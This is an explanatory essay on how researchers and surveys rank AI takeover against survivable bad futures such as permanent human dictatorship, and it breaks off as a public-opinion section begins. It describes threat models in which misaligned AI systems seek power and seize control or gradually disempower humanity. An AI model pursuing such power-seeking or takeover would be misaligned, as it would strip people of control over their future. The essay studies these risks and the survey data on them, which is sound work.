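# How people rank AI takeover against bad futures in which humanity survives

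## The outcomes being compared and what it means to rank them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could go badly wrong in several ways, and people who study the subject disagree about which would be worst. In some of the futures they fear, everyone dies. In others, people survive under the control of AI systems, under a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, under a single dominant state, or in the ruins of a great war. Ranking these outcomes means judging how bad each is compared with the rest. This matters for policy because a policy that lowers the risk of one disaster often raises the risk of another.

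Suppose a government must choose between two ways of developing powerful AI. Letting many companies compete would add one percentage point to the chance that AI systems seize control of the world. Putting all the work into one closely guarded state project would avoid that added risk, but would add five percentage points to the chance that the project's leader becomes a permanent dictator. An official who picks the state project based on these invented numbers is treating AI takeover as at least five times as bad as the dictatorship. A person's trade-off ratio is the number of percentage points of one risk they would accept to remove one percentage point of another.

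### The outcomes

Extinction needs a careful definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and that it would be no disaster if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species. People fear the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize decisive power over the world against human wishes. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains why some researchers take this seriously. AI systems may come to exceed people in ability and number, and they may be used throughout the world's armies and economies. Some will probably pursue goals, and money, technology and control help with almost any goal. The worry is that these systems will be misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their makers or humanity intended. Bales doubts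 that AI systems will seek power insatiably, but thinks the possibility deserves study. A takeover might kill everyone or leave survivors, so anyone who calls takeover worse than dictatorship has to say which kind of takeover they mean.

Humanity could also lose control without a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human needs largely because they cannot run without human labour and thought. Once AI can do the work, firms that keep people in charge lose out to firms that don't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. The paper describes two possible economic outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than now, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people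 for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Either this slow process or a takeover with survivors could produce permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but can never again control its own future.

In the remaining outcomes, humans stay in charge. In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to seize decisive power over a country or the world. Stable totalitarianism is a worldwide totalitarian regime that lasts for an extremely long time. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, takes the idea from the economist Bryan Caplan, whose argument starts from how past totalitarian regimes ended. Foreign armies defeated some, and others softened after a dictator died, partly because the successors had heard how people lived in freer countries. A world regime would have no foreign enemies or freer neighbours,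 and better surveillance or longer-lived rulers could remove the remaining ways for it to end.

One-state dominance means that one state uses AI to gain a lead that no other state can contest. That state may be and remain a democracy, so some people see this outcome as a danger and others as a protection. The last outcome is a great war that leaves survivors. Greaves describes a grim version in which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. In a milder version, advanced civilisation returns.

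A survival-preserving bad outcome is any lasting bad future in which humanity still exists. Many of these futures last because of lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed so firmly that later generations cannot change them. We can distinguish the outcomes fairly well by asking whether people survive, who rules, and whether anyone can undo the result.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Who rules? | Can it be undone? |
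|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | No | No human being | No |
| AI takeover without survivors | No | AI systems | No |
| AI takeover with survivors | Yes | AI systems | Unlikely while the AI systems stay stronger |
| Gradual loss of human influence | At first; perhaps not later | Markets and states that run on AI | Perhaps early on, less and less later |
| Human takeover | Most do | One person or a small group | Depends on whether the rulers achieve lock-in |
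| Stable totalitarianism | Yes | A single world regime | Hardly, for an extremely long time |
| One-state dominance | Yes | One state's government | Perhaps, through change inside that state |
| Great war with survivors | Some do | Whoever is left | Depends on whether civilisation recovers |

### What people lose when they lose power

Bales distinguishes three of the losses that "disempowerment" covers. Domination means that someone else holds illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach's power over a team is legitimate, and does not disempower the players, because they have agreed to it and benefit from it. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for instance by getting food and shelter or forming friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole no longer influences the direction civilisation takes.

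A human dictator armed with AI would dominate nearly everyone and might well incapacitate them, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, since a human would still make the large decisions. An AI takeover could instead leave people safe and free in their daily lives while AI systems decide everything that shapes the long run. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and rank these futures differently, because one cares most about how individuals live and the other about whether any human is in control. Bales does not settle how bad each loss is, and remarks only that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control. Bales also concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is still speculative.

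### Why some futures with survivors count as existential catastrophes

The worst outcomes are usually called "existential catastrophes", a term that covers more than extinction. According to Greaves, the most cited definition is probably the 2013 version of one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It includes the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and also "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both definitions are based on the future that a disaster takes away. On this view, extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents everything good that could have followed, and a world dictatorship that lasts until humanity dies out prevents most of that too.

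In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord counts a regime as an existential catastrophe if it shuts off almost all of humanity's chances of a worthy future. The regime doesn't have to be inescapable or last millions of years. If those chances are still open when it falls, the episode was "a dark age in our story" rather than an existential catastrophe.

Greaves makes the test more exact with a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity is extinct, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. If "potential" meant the best future that is still possible, nothing much would have been lost, because the best future is still possible. That seems wrong. Greaves therefore works with expected value, the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In simplified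 form, an event is an existential catastrophe if

*loss of expected value from the event > α × loss of expected value from immediate, painless extinction*

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose, for illustration, that the expected value of humanity's future is 100, extinction is worth 0, and a successful revolt would bring the value back to 100. If the future under the regime is worth 5, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of a successful revolt is worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The takeover has destroyed about 94% of the value, which meets both the 50% and 90% thresholds. If the future under the regime is worth 40, the total is about 41, and the loss of 59% meets only the 50% threshold. The small chance of escape makes little difference. The result depends mostly on how bad life under the regime would be, which people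 disagree about.

In another of Greaves's cases, "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes for a successful revolt. Greaves holds that the catastrophe happened when the regime took over, and that discovering the truth later would only be evidence of it. People living under such a regime could not tell a temporary dark age from a permanent one, so anyone who now sorts future dictatorships into reversible and irreversible is making a forecast.

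### Whose idea of a good future?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that these definitions build in the values of a small group. They call the underlying outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: that moving beyond the human condition to posthuman forms of life has value, that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, and that effects on the far future can outweigh the needs of people alive today. Bostrom's fuller account treats any lasting failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. This puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same class as a billion years of sustainable, fairly shared human life without major new technology. Cremer and Kemp expect many people would find this grouping strange.

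Ord avoids naming a goal by proposing that humanity first make itself safe and then take a long time to reflect on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot identify threats to something they have not yet defined. The word "dystopia" also assumes a view about which societies are good.

They concede the reasonable counterargument that almost nobody would want to live in certain futures, such as a nuclear winter, and that some events would remove a great many good options whatever one's values. Greaves gives a different answer, that a value-free definition might not help much. People who disagree about ethics can either share a definition that mentions value and argue over which events fit it, or share a plain list of events and argue over how bad they are. Greaves finds neither clearly better for discussion, and suggests that researchers keep the value-laden concept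 while studying particular dangers, such as AI-enabled lock-in, in more neutral terms.

These replies work well for extinction and for a miserable world tyranny, which are bad on most ethical views. They are weaker for cases in between, such as a comfortable loss of influence to AI or the mild rule of one dominant state, where using the term "existential catastrophe" already assumes a disputed judgment about how bad the outcome is. Greaves acknowledges that even the comparison with extinction is disputable, because extinction is not enormously bad on some ethical theories, and people who hold those theories may still count a totalitarian takeover as one of the worst catastrophes. Calling both extinction and permanent dictatorship existential catastrophes is therefore no evidence that they are equally bad.

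Cremer and Kemp would like researchers to divide the subject into three parts. "Extinction ethics" would cover how good or bad it would be for humanity to end, and "existential ethics" would cover how good or bad different forms of society are. The third part would be the study of what causes catastrophes and how probable they are. This is useful advice for anyone ranking outcomes, even if they keep Bostrom's or Ord's definition.

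### Order, distance and four separate questions

An ordinal ranking orders outcomes from best to worst, and a cardinal ranking also gives the size of the gaps between them. Two officials might agree that extinction is worse than permanent dictatorship, but one thinks dictatorship destroys 90% as much value as extinction and the other thinks 10%. They share an ordinal ranking but will disagree about the choice between competition and the guarded state project, at least if the AI takeover in question would kill everyone. The first official will refuse to add five percentage points of dictatorship risk to remove one point of takeover risk, and the second will accept.

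People also confuse four questions that can have different answers: how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be, how much it worries them, and how much effort it deserves. The 80,000 Hours profile of stable totalitarianism addresses three of them separately. Caplan estimates a 5% risk of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years, and 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower. Yet it says that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or possibly worse. It knew of nobody working on the problem full time, which is a reason for an extra person to take it up, but it recommended the work only "sometimes" because it knew of fewer high-impact opportunities there than on its top priorities.

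Worry is harder to interpret because it depends on both how likely and how bad an outcome seems, as well as on things like vividness or personal exposure. Someone more worried about dictatorship than about AI takeover may think dictatorship is worse, or may think it is milder but far more likely. A survey that asks researchers only how concerned they are can't distinguish between these views.

### A scale with an empty universe at zero

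Some people would say that fine distinctions of this kind are unnecessary. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common view among those who expect superintelligent AI, which is that outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on whether humanity solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the intended goals. A graded scale makes room for everything in between. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares published one, with seven categories that came largely from his colleague Rob Bensinger:

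- Strong utopia: humanity achieves at least 95% of the value the future could have held.
- Weak utopia: more than 5% of the value is missing, but the future is at least as good as a reachable universe full of glorious human civilisations, where far fewer bad things happen for no reason.
- Pretty good: worse than that, but at least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
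- Conscious meh: worse again, though no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience in it.
- Unconscious meh: in the same range, but with little or no conscious experience. Soares's example is a universe that an AI has filled with tiny, pointless molecular shapes.
- Weak dystopia: worse than an empty universe.
- Strong dystopia: about as bad as physics allows.

Soares and Bensinger's categories use the empty universe as a zero point, which separates futures that are better than nothing from futures that are worse. Greaves's formula needs no zero point because it compares only the sizes of losses. But having one makes it easy to say that some bad outcomes in which humanity survives could be worse than an empty universe, a possibility that the word "catastrophe" tends to obscure. Apart from the 95% line, the categories rank futures without specifying how much better one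 is than another. They also leave "good" undefined, so each person who uses them has to supply their own values, and Cremer and Kemp's objection applies again.

Soares used the scale to compare four scenarios, and he expected a large drop in value from each one to the next. In the best scenario, humans have solved every problem involved in aiming superintelligent AI at what people would ideally want. In the second, humans somehow never build superintelligence. In the third, a randomly chosen alien species that has aligned its own superintelligence takes over. In the worst, humans build misaligned AI.

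The first step is based on the view that working out what the future should contain, and bringing it about, are very hard problems on which far greater intelligence would help. Soares still thought unaided humans would mostly do well if no aliens interfered. His odds come to about 80% for one of the two utopias and a little over 1% for a weak dystopia. Aliens rank lower because their values would probably overlap only partly with human ones. He was less sure of this step, and noted that shared values could even make aliens more dangerous, since a creature that cares about some of the same things can also do terrible things with them. Misaligned AI ranks below aliens because evolution shaped both humans and aliens, which gives them some chance of caring about similar things, while machine training selects for different qualities. Soares also expected most such AI systems to have no conscious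 experience, and the future they produced to be simple and repetitive.

This ranking is one researcher's view from 2022, and Soares called its numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff. It also doesn't rank permanent dictatorship. The top scenario assumes that humanity has already aimed its superintelligence at good ends, which excludes a ruler who has aimed one at his own. Soares's optimism about unaided humans also depends on people always being free to leave a failing society and start another. Without that freedom, he saw a big chance that humanity would get stuck in a bad state.

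Soares expected a misaligned AI to leave a universe with close to zero value. Someone who accepts that would rank a human dictatorship above AI takeover if most lives under the dictatorship were still worth living, however much freedom people had lost, and below takeover if those lives were so bad that an empty universe would be preferable.

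## What surveys of researchers show

A survey could show how many other researchers share Soares's ranking. Several groups have asked AI researchers and people who work on AI risk how likely various disasters are, how much concern each one deserves, or where more effort should go. No published survey appears to have asked researchers directly which disaster would be worst, so we have to work out how much their other answers reveal about how they would rank the disasters.

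### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. It invited people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals, offered them $50, and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. Most were not specialists in AI risk. Only about 10% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025). AI has advanced a lot since 2023 and opinions may have changed with it, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

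Respondents who reached the extinction question saw one of three versions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the median and mean answers:

| What respondents estimated | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
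| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All three versions ask how likely extinction or disempowerment is and combine the two in one number. A researcher who answers 10% may mean nine percentage points for extinction and one for disempowerment, or the reverse. The word "similarly" also requires respondents to judge how bad disempowerment would be, and the surveys don't record that judgment. A researcher who thinks gentle rule by AI would be tolerable may leave it out of the estimate, while one who thinks any loss of control is as bad as death will include it.

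Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains the choice in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The group wanted to cover every outcome that would effectively end humanity, whether or not everyone died. Grace accepts that this leaves the share of literal extinction unclear, and suspects it is low. Some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often worry more about those. Grace also warns against shortening the result to "risk of extinction", since the two halves of the survey's phrase may bring different causes to mind.

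Another AI Impacts question bears slightly more on how bad researchers think these outcomes would be. It asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category received a mean of 9%, well below the means of 14% to 19% for extinction or severe disempowerment. If we take both sets of numbers literally, some researchers must expect a severe disempowerment that they would not call extremely bad.

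That reading probably infers too much from the gap between the estimates. Dividing 100% among five categories is a different task from naming a single probability, and small changes in wording changed other answers in this survey a lot. For example, respondents expected machines to outperform people at all tasks about 70 years before machines could fully automate all occupations, though the two milestones are nearly the same. The gap was also much smaller a year earlier. In the 2022 survey, the "extremely bad" category received a mean of 14%, and the broadest question about extinction or disempowerment received 15.7%, according to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) interprets the closeness of the 2022 answers as a sign that many people who chose "extremely bad" had a disaster on the scale of extinction in mind.

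AI Impacts asked about dictators and misaligned AI separately, but only about how much concern each deserves. It asked 1,345 respondents to rate eleven scenarios for the next thirty years on a four-point scale from no concern to extreme concern. For "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population", 73% chose substantial or extreme concern. Two scenarios described misaligned AI. In one, a powerful system whose goals are not set right causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals gain great power, and people have less say in decisions. More than 30% chose substantial or extreme concern for each of these, but neither was among the top five scenarios, the fifth of which had 71%. When Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven by extreme concern alone, authoritarian control came third, the misaligned-AI catastrophe seventh and the reduced human role tenth.

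Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate how disastrous a scenario seems from how likely it seems, so the survey doesn't show that AI researchers would rather lose power to machines than to a dictator. The most common worry, at 86%, was the spread of false information through things like deepfakes, and few of those respondents can have thought deepfakes worse than a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system. The item about authoritarian rulers is also much milder than a human takeover, since its wording would fit a national dictatorship that uses AI for surveillance and falls after ten years.

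AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", and they do not seem to have appeared since.

A newer study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked separately about loss of life and loss of freedom, though it too asked only how likely they were. In May and June 2026, AI experts made forecasts for a world in which AI advances rapidly by 2030. The median expert gave a 5% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and roughly a 25% chance that by 2040 at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian. Suppose someone accepts both forecasts and thinks the mass deaths would be four times as bad. If the loss of the democracies counts as 1 unit of harm, its expected harm is 25%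 × 1 = 0.25, compared with 5% × 4 = 0.20 for the catastrophe. That person would reasonably worry more about losing the democracies, even though they consider the mass deaths much worse.

### Which catastrophe specialists thought likeliest

In 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a narrower question to 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked each respondent to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability of five scenarios for how it happened, plus a sixth option, "other scenarios". In three of the five, powerful misaligned AI systems take control of the future. The other two start with human choices, either a war that AI makes worse or deliberate misuse of AI.

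The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". The five medians were close because respondents favoured different scenarios. Every scenario received a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median self-rated certainty of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

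Together, the three scenarios of control by misaligned AI received a median probability of 50%. So even among specialists in 2020, when the field was much smaller, a typical respondent thought an AI catastrophe was about as likely to come from something else. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had also become less inclined to expect the best-known scenario, in which one AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett cautioned that this could mean researchers had come to doubt that scenario, or only that they now expected some other disaster to happen first.

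The survey does not show which scenario respondents thought worst, because it asked them to start by assuming a catastrophe of the gravest kind. The definition covered both extinction and cases where people survive but poor use of AI leaves them permanently and drastically short of their potential. A respondent who gave 30% to misuse might therefore have pictured either an engineered plague or an unbreakable dictatorship. The definition even included a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented if somebody had built one in time. The researchers had intended this, but later agreed that their instructions did not make it clear.

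### The 2026 summit survey

The survey most relevant to the choice between AI takeover and human takeover dates from February 2026. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk, surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs the summit.

Respondents first estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the respondents gave between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. This question is about likelihood and has the same defect as the AI Impacts question, and respondents' comments show how much that matters.

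One respondent put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that this "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third used the word only for futures that keep few or none of our values, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares many of them. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their own time even now. In Bales's terms, the fourth respondent was thinking about the lives of individuals, while the others were thinking about who or what shapes the long run. An average of their numbers is hard to interpret because they were estimating the probability of different things.

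The organisers then asked whether the community that works on existential risks should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to each of several problems. Answers ran from "much less", scored −2, to "much more", scored +2. AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest mean score, at +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it. Work on "better futures", which tries to improve the futures in which humanity survives, averaged +0.51, and misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

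The mean for misaligned AI was only slightly negative, at −0.14 across 59 people. The minus sign attracted attention because many people in this field entered it because of misaligned AI. But the answers total only about eight points below zero, so eight people could have cancelled the result by answering "about the same" instead of "less". If a typical answer lay about one point from the average, which is plausible on a scale of this length, the standard error, a measure of how far chance might move the mean, would be 1/√59, or about 0.13. The result for human takeover would then be six standard errors above zero, while the result for misaligned AI would be about one below, which is weak evidence that such people lean either way.

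Expected dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) explain nearly all of the respondents' overall lean towards less work on misaligned AI. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave it even odds of existing by 2033. Respondents who put that date at 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards less.

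This split strongly suggests that the answers reflect something other than how bad respondents think a takeover would be. A takeover in 2031 would be about as terrible as one in 2040, so expecting AGI sooner is no reason to think a takeover would be worse. An earlier date could make a takeover seem more likely, though, because it leaves less time to learn how to make AI systems safe. Respondents who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). The two groups may also have different values, which the survey did not ask about.

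Some respondents explained their votes. One thought all the problems deserved much more support, and answered mainly according to which seemed most neglected. Another wanted more work on human takeover because they considered it an important threat that politicians and the public might grasp more easily. A third wanted less spending on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas the danger of an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies. These are sensible reasons to move money and people, and none of them depends on a dictatorship being worse than an AI takeover.

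The attendees' memos came closer to a comparison of importance. The organisers found broad agreement in them that the concentration of power, lock-in and entrenched authoritarian rule "could be equally important to alignment" and deserved far more attention. But importance usually combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, and the attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going. An attendee who thinks alignment is nearly solved will give more weight to the dangers of aligned AI in the wrong hands, even if their view of which outcome is worse hasn't changed.

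### The dispute over the summit's guest list and reading

Soon after the organisers published the results, a critic argued that the poll had largely measured agreement within one circle. The organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, recommended memos in which prominent members of the same circle urged more work on human takeover, then polled the guests and presented the outcome as the opinion of leaders in the field. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

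One of the organisers accepted part of this, agreeing that the guests shared a concern with existential risk, that some talks and several of the most popular memos stressed human takeover, and that some people answered after reading the memos. But the organisers highlighted memos only at the start, and soon began ordering them by attendees' votes. Those votes moved memos about the risks of aligned AI up the list, while some highlighted memos did less well. The organiser also thought it likely that many people had answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, and that many had thought about the questions long before. Answers sorted by date would test the claim about timing, but nobody has published them.

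*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an experiment at Harvard in which 89 people answered a version of the AI Impacts extinction question before and after an hour-long event. At the event, Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The mean estimate rose by six percentage points overall, by twelve among those who had known little about the subject, and by three among those who had already known a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate. The parallel is loose because the audience had chosen to attend, few of them were researchers, and the question concerned likelihood. Still, the experiment suggests that a few memos would not have produced most of a result as lopsided as 43 out of 59 among people who think about these problems for a living.

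The guest list is harder to correct for. Another commenter named five groups with distinct views on existential risk: the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works; campaigners for a pause in AI development; academic machine-learning researchers; people who study safety as a social and political problem; and people around the AI company Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. People who campaign for a pause may well rank the priorities differently, so leaving out a group could change the average, and correcting for the memos would not fix that. The commenter also doubted whether a gathering of that size consists mainly of leaders.

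The critic also found the question confusing. "On the current margin" could mean that more money is coming and respondents should say where it would help, in which case a person can vote for more of everything. It could also mean that the total is fixed, so more work on one problem requires less on another. A respondent who read it the second way and wanted more work on human takeover had to take resources from another problem, and the best-funded one was the obvious choice. If the group included both kinds of reader, a score of −0.14 for misaligned AI is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how seriously they take it.

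### Sixteen rankings and the Borda count

The philosopher William MacAskill ran a separate survey at the same summit. Only 16 people filled it in, and MacAskill warned that they were probably self-selected. They ranked nine areas by how highly they would prioritize each when assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. Governing the world after AGI tied for third with AI's effects on how people reason, coordinate and make decisions. Biological risks came fifth.

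MacAskill combined the 16 lists with a Borda count, which turns positions into points. With nine areas, a first place can earn 8 points, a second place 7, and so on down to 0 for last place. The area with the most points wins. The method uses each person's whole list and favors areas that nearly everyone ranks high over areas that some people rank high and others rank low.

For that reason, a Borda winner need not be most people's first choice. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine of the 16 put misaligned AI first and concentration of power second, while the other seven put concentration of power first and misaligned AI fifth. Misaligned AI earns 9 × 8 + 7 × 4 = 100 points. Concentration of power earns 9 × 7 + 7 × 8 = 119 and wins, although a majority ranked misaligned AI first. The points also depend on which other areas are on the list, since the seven can rank misaligned AI fifth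 only if there are enough other areas to put above it.

Another limitation of Borda points is that they treat every step on a person's list as equal. Someone who thinks two areas almost tie and someone who thinks the first matters a hundred times more both contribute a gap of one point. Because people only ranked their priorities, the point totals don't measure how much more one area matters to them than another, still less how bad the outcomes would be.

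### How neglect can produce a high priority

Both summit surveys asked where the next unit of effort should go, and the answer depends heavily on how many people already work on each problem. The first few researchers on a problem usually find the easiest and most valuable things to do. One simple way to model this is to assume that each doubling of the workforce removes the same additional share of the risk. The value of one more worker is then roughly

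*probability of the disaster × badness × tractability ÷ number of people already working on it*

where tractability means how much a given proportional increase in effort reduces the risk.

MacAskill estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put between ten and a hundred times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of human power. At the lower figure, 1,000 people might work on AI takeover and 100 on human takeover. A respondent might consider the two equally likely and equally tractable, but think AI takeover five times as bad. One more worker on AI takeover would then be worth 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005, in arbitrary units, and one more on human takeover 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01. This respondent should vote for more work on human takeover, and for less on AI takeover if the total is fixed, despite believing that AI takeover is worse.

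If ten times as many people work on AI takeover as on human takeover, and the two are equally likely and tractable, a preference for adding people to work on human takeover shows only that the respondent thinks it more than one-tenth as bad as AI takeover. At a hundred to one, the threshold falls to one-hundredth. Nearly everyone who worries about dictatorship at all would pass that threshold, including people who would put survival far ahead of freedom. The assumption about doubling may be wrong, and a field can be so small that a newcomer has nobody to learn from, but the effect will exist in some form wherever returns diminish. MacAskill saw the growing interest in human takeover partly as a correction of this imbalance.

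The same reasoning applies to the respondents' lean toward moving resources away from misaligned AI. Even if the 59 respondents had voted overwhelmingly for this, they might only have thought the field had grown enough for the next person to be more useful elsewhere.

### A vote on preventing extinction or improving survival

In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, invited its users to vote on a related question. *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) describes the statement they voted on, which was that, on the margin, "reducing the chance of our extinction" is better work than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Users placed their avatars on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" and could attach a comment. A footnote told voters to consider where the next talented person or willing funder would do most good,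 so this question was also about priorities.

Another footnote, which caused more trouble, defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, not only of humans. Under this definition, it does not count as extinction if AI systems kill every human and go on to build their own civilisation. MacAskill, who took part, separated "human extinction" from "total extinction" for this reason, and pointed out that most work on AI alignment then counts as improving the futures in which "we" survive. Someone who most fears an AI takeover that leaves no humans alive should therefore lean towards "disagree" if they take the question literally.

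Not everyone read the question that way. In the forum's *Discussion Thread*, one voter who agreed fairly strongly ignored the footnote because it contradicted the ordinary meaning of extinction. Another followed the footnote and counted most AI risk under improving the future, but expected other people to count it as extinction. Someone replying for the forum suggested, as a compromise, counting a world as extinct if the surviving AI systems were not conscious or had no moral value. An objector answered that voters would then have to agree on what is morally valuable before they could agree on what the question meant.

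Voters also gave different kinds of reasons. Several thought that improving the future mattered more, but voted for preventing extinction because they saw no reliable way to improve the future. One of them added that preventing extinction looks good on most moral views, while past generations' visions of a good future often look bad now. Voters who held that only reducing suffering matters saw nothing bad in extinction itself, but much to fear in a long future full of misery. One voter focused on likelihood, believing that alignment would turn out to be easy and that the real danger was governments or companies using AI to lock humanity into a dystopia.

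The forum presented the final vote in its *Best of* post as an image, without stating an average or a count. Exact figures would not help much, because a vote of "disagree" could come from someone who thinks misery is worse than extinction, counts AI takeover as survival, or thinks too many people already work on preventing extinction. The written reasons are better evidence than the vote. They show that people in this community hold sharply different views about how bad these futures are, but not how common each view is, since anyone could vote without giving a reason.

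### The question that no survey has asked

A survey that measured badness would have to take away every other reason for preferring one answer. It would tell respondents to assume that an outcome happens, so that its likelihood does not matter, and would leave out the question of who should work on what. It would also have to describe each outcome in enough detail that two people who disagree are disagreeing about the same future. A suitable question might run as follows:

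> Imagine two futures. In the first, a misaligned AI system painlessly kills every human in 2040, and nothing conscious ever again lives on Earth or spreads from it. In the second, one person uses AI in 2040 to become ruler of the world. People have enough food and medical care, but they cannot choose their leaders, speak freely or leave, and neither they nor their descendants can ever change this. Considering everyone who would be affected, now or later, which future is worse, or are they equally bad?

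The answers would rank the two futures but not show how much worse one is than the other. To measure that, the survey would ask about a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raises the chance of the dictatorship. Respondents would be told that humanity remains free and secure if neither happens, and asked for the largest rise in the chance of the dictatorship they would accept. An answer of five points would mean that they consider extinction five times as bad as the dictatorship, while half a point would mean that they consider the dictatorship twice as bad as extinction. The survey should also let people refuse any rise or accept a rise of any size, because some moral views do not allow such trades.

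The sentence about what happens otherwise is necessary because, by Greaves's definition, how bad a catastrophe is depends on the future it replaces. A respondent who expects humanity to do poorly anyway will see less to lose in both outcomes, and the loss may shrink by a different proportion in each.

The researchers would then change one detail at a time and give different versions to random groups, as AI Impacts does. In one version, the AI system would leave humans alive and comfortable. In another, the dictator would be cruel, or would have a 1% chance of falling, as in Greaves's case of the narrow escape hatch. In a third, the AI systems that replace humanity would be conscious and happy. If answers shift a lot when people suffer more under the dictator, respondents care mostly about how individuals live. If answers shift only when a human replaces an AI system as ruler, respondents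 care mostly about whether humanity keeps control. Before sending out the survey, the researchers should have a few people answer aloud and explain what they take each question to mean. AI Impacts already tests its questions this way, and such a test could catch problems like the one with "our extinction".

The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording. The 2023 survey covered a broad range of AI researchers, most of whom had thought little about these futures. The respondents at the summit had thought about them a great deal and mostly knew one another. Asking both groups the same questions would show whether specialists rank the outcomes differently from other researchers or only expect different outcomes.

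## What the public chooses

Members of the public have answered a few questions that are closer to a real choice than those put to researchers. Some people chose between a delay and a monopoly, and others judged how much worse extinction would be than a disaster with survivors. Their answers are relevant to parts of the choice between an AI takeover and a human dictatorship, though none of them had to make that choice.

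### A ten-year delay or a monopoly

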